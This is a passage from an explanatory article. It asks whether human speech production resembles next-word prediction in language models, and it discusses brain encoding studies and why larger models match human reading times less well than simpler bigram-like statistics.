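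The case for a deeper similarity also relies mainly on representations. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue that language models succeed because they learn statistical patterns and encode them across many simple units, and that the brain may have arrived at a similar solution. They suggest that a single pattern of activity can reflect a word's sound, grammar and meaning at once, without needing separate systems of rules.

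Even if this is right, we can't infer from it the order in which people choose words, because a diffusion model or a speaker with a complete plan could use the same kind of representation.

Evidence about prediction comes mostly from listeners and readers. People's guesses about the next word resemble a model's, and their brains respond less strongly to predictable words. Researchers agree less about whether brain activity before a word reflects a prediction of that particular word.

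None of these recordings shows that speakers choose words one at a time. An encoding model usually lines up brain activity with the start of each word in the finished speech, so the words will appear in spoken order even if the speaker chose them in another order. To learn the order in which speakers choose words, researchers have to look for brain activity related to later words while the speaker is still saying earlier ones, as Morgan and colleagues did with sentences about cartoon characters.

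### Better language models, worse predictors of reading times

People read predictable words faster. Until about 2022, the more accurately a language model predicted text, the better its probabilities matched reading times. Among newer models, the more accurate ones match reading times less well. If people predicted words as language models do, we might expect better models to give a better account of human behaviour.

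Oh and Linzen think these models have become too good at prediction. A child encounters at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 models trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. Models also retain their training text much better than people remember what they read. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model predicts "Tupelo", but many readers do not. Such names contribute to the mismatch between model predictions and human reading times, which is smaller for models trained on less text.

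Models also remember the text in front of them better than people do. When a passage is repeated, a model can predict the second copy almost perfectly, whereas people reading it again speed up much less than they would if they remembered every word. Sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb, are very hard for readers. Large models' probabilities predict that these sentences should be only slightly harder than ordinary ones, perhaps because the models can keep several interpretations open at once.

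*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that reading times depend mainly on much simpler statistics, such as bigram probability, the probability of a word given only the word before it. In "a glass of water", the bigram probability of "water" depends only on "of", so it is much lower than the probability a large model would give, which also depends on "glass".

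One study compared word statistics with the eye movements of 470 people reading 55 short passages. A word's overall frequency and its probability given the preceding word (its bigram probability) matched reading times better than statistics based on two or more preceding words. The study also tested a family of language models at different stages of training. Their predictions generally matched reading times best when they most resembled these simple statistics. In earlier studies of the same models, both the match and the resemblance peaked after roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens.

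The speed of reading may explain why. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and their brains need more than 100 milliseconds to prepare the next eye movement. Michaelov and Levy calculate that readers typically start preparing to leave a word no more than about 450 milliseconds after first looking at the previous one. At that point, they may still be working out how the previous word fits into the sentence. A prediction based on the last word or two could be ready in time, but one based on the whole context might not be.

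The two explanations are compatible, since a reader with a poor memory for earlier words would have to rely more on recent ones. The evidence for both is mostly correlational. Many things about a model change during training, so two measures peaking together doesn't prove that one explains the other. Michaelov and Levy accept that words further back can affect reading.

All this is only indirect evidence about speaking. Readers have to keep up with words someone else chose, and their eyes often move past a word before they have fully understood it. Speakers can pause, and they know what they want to say. They may also remember what they meant even when they have forgotten their exact words.

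The mismatch also doesn't refute the idea that people generate language by predicting the next word, because they could do so with a poorer memory for earlier words than the models have. But it weakens arguments based on the models' success, since the models that write best are not the ones that best match human readers. Researchers could test the idea more directly using the pauses in the hospital conversations. They could check whether larger models predict the length of the pauses better or worse than small ones, and whether knowing what a speaker was trying to say improves the prediction further.
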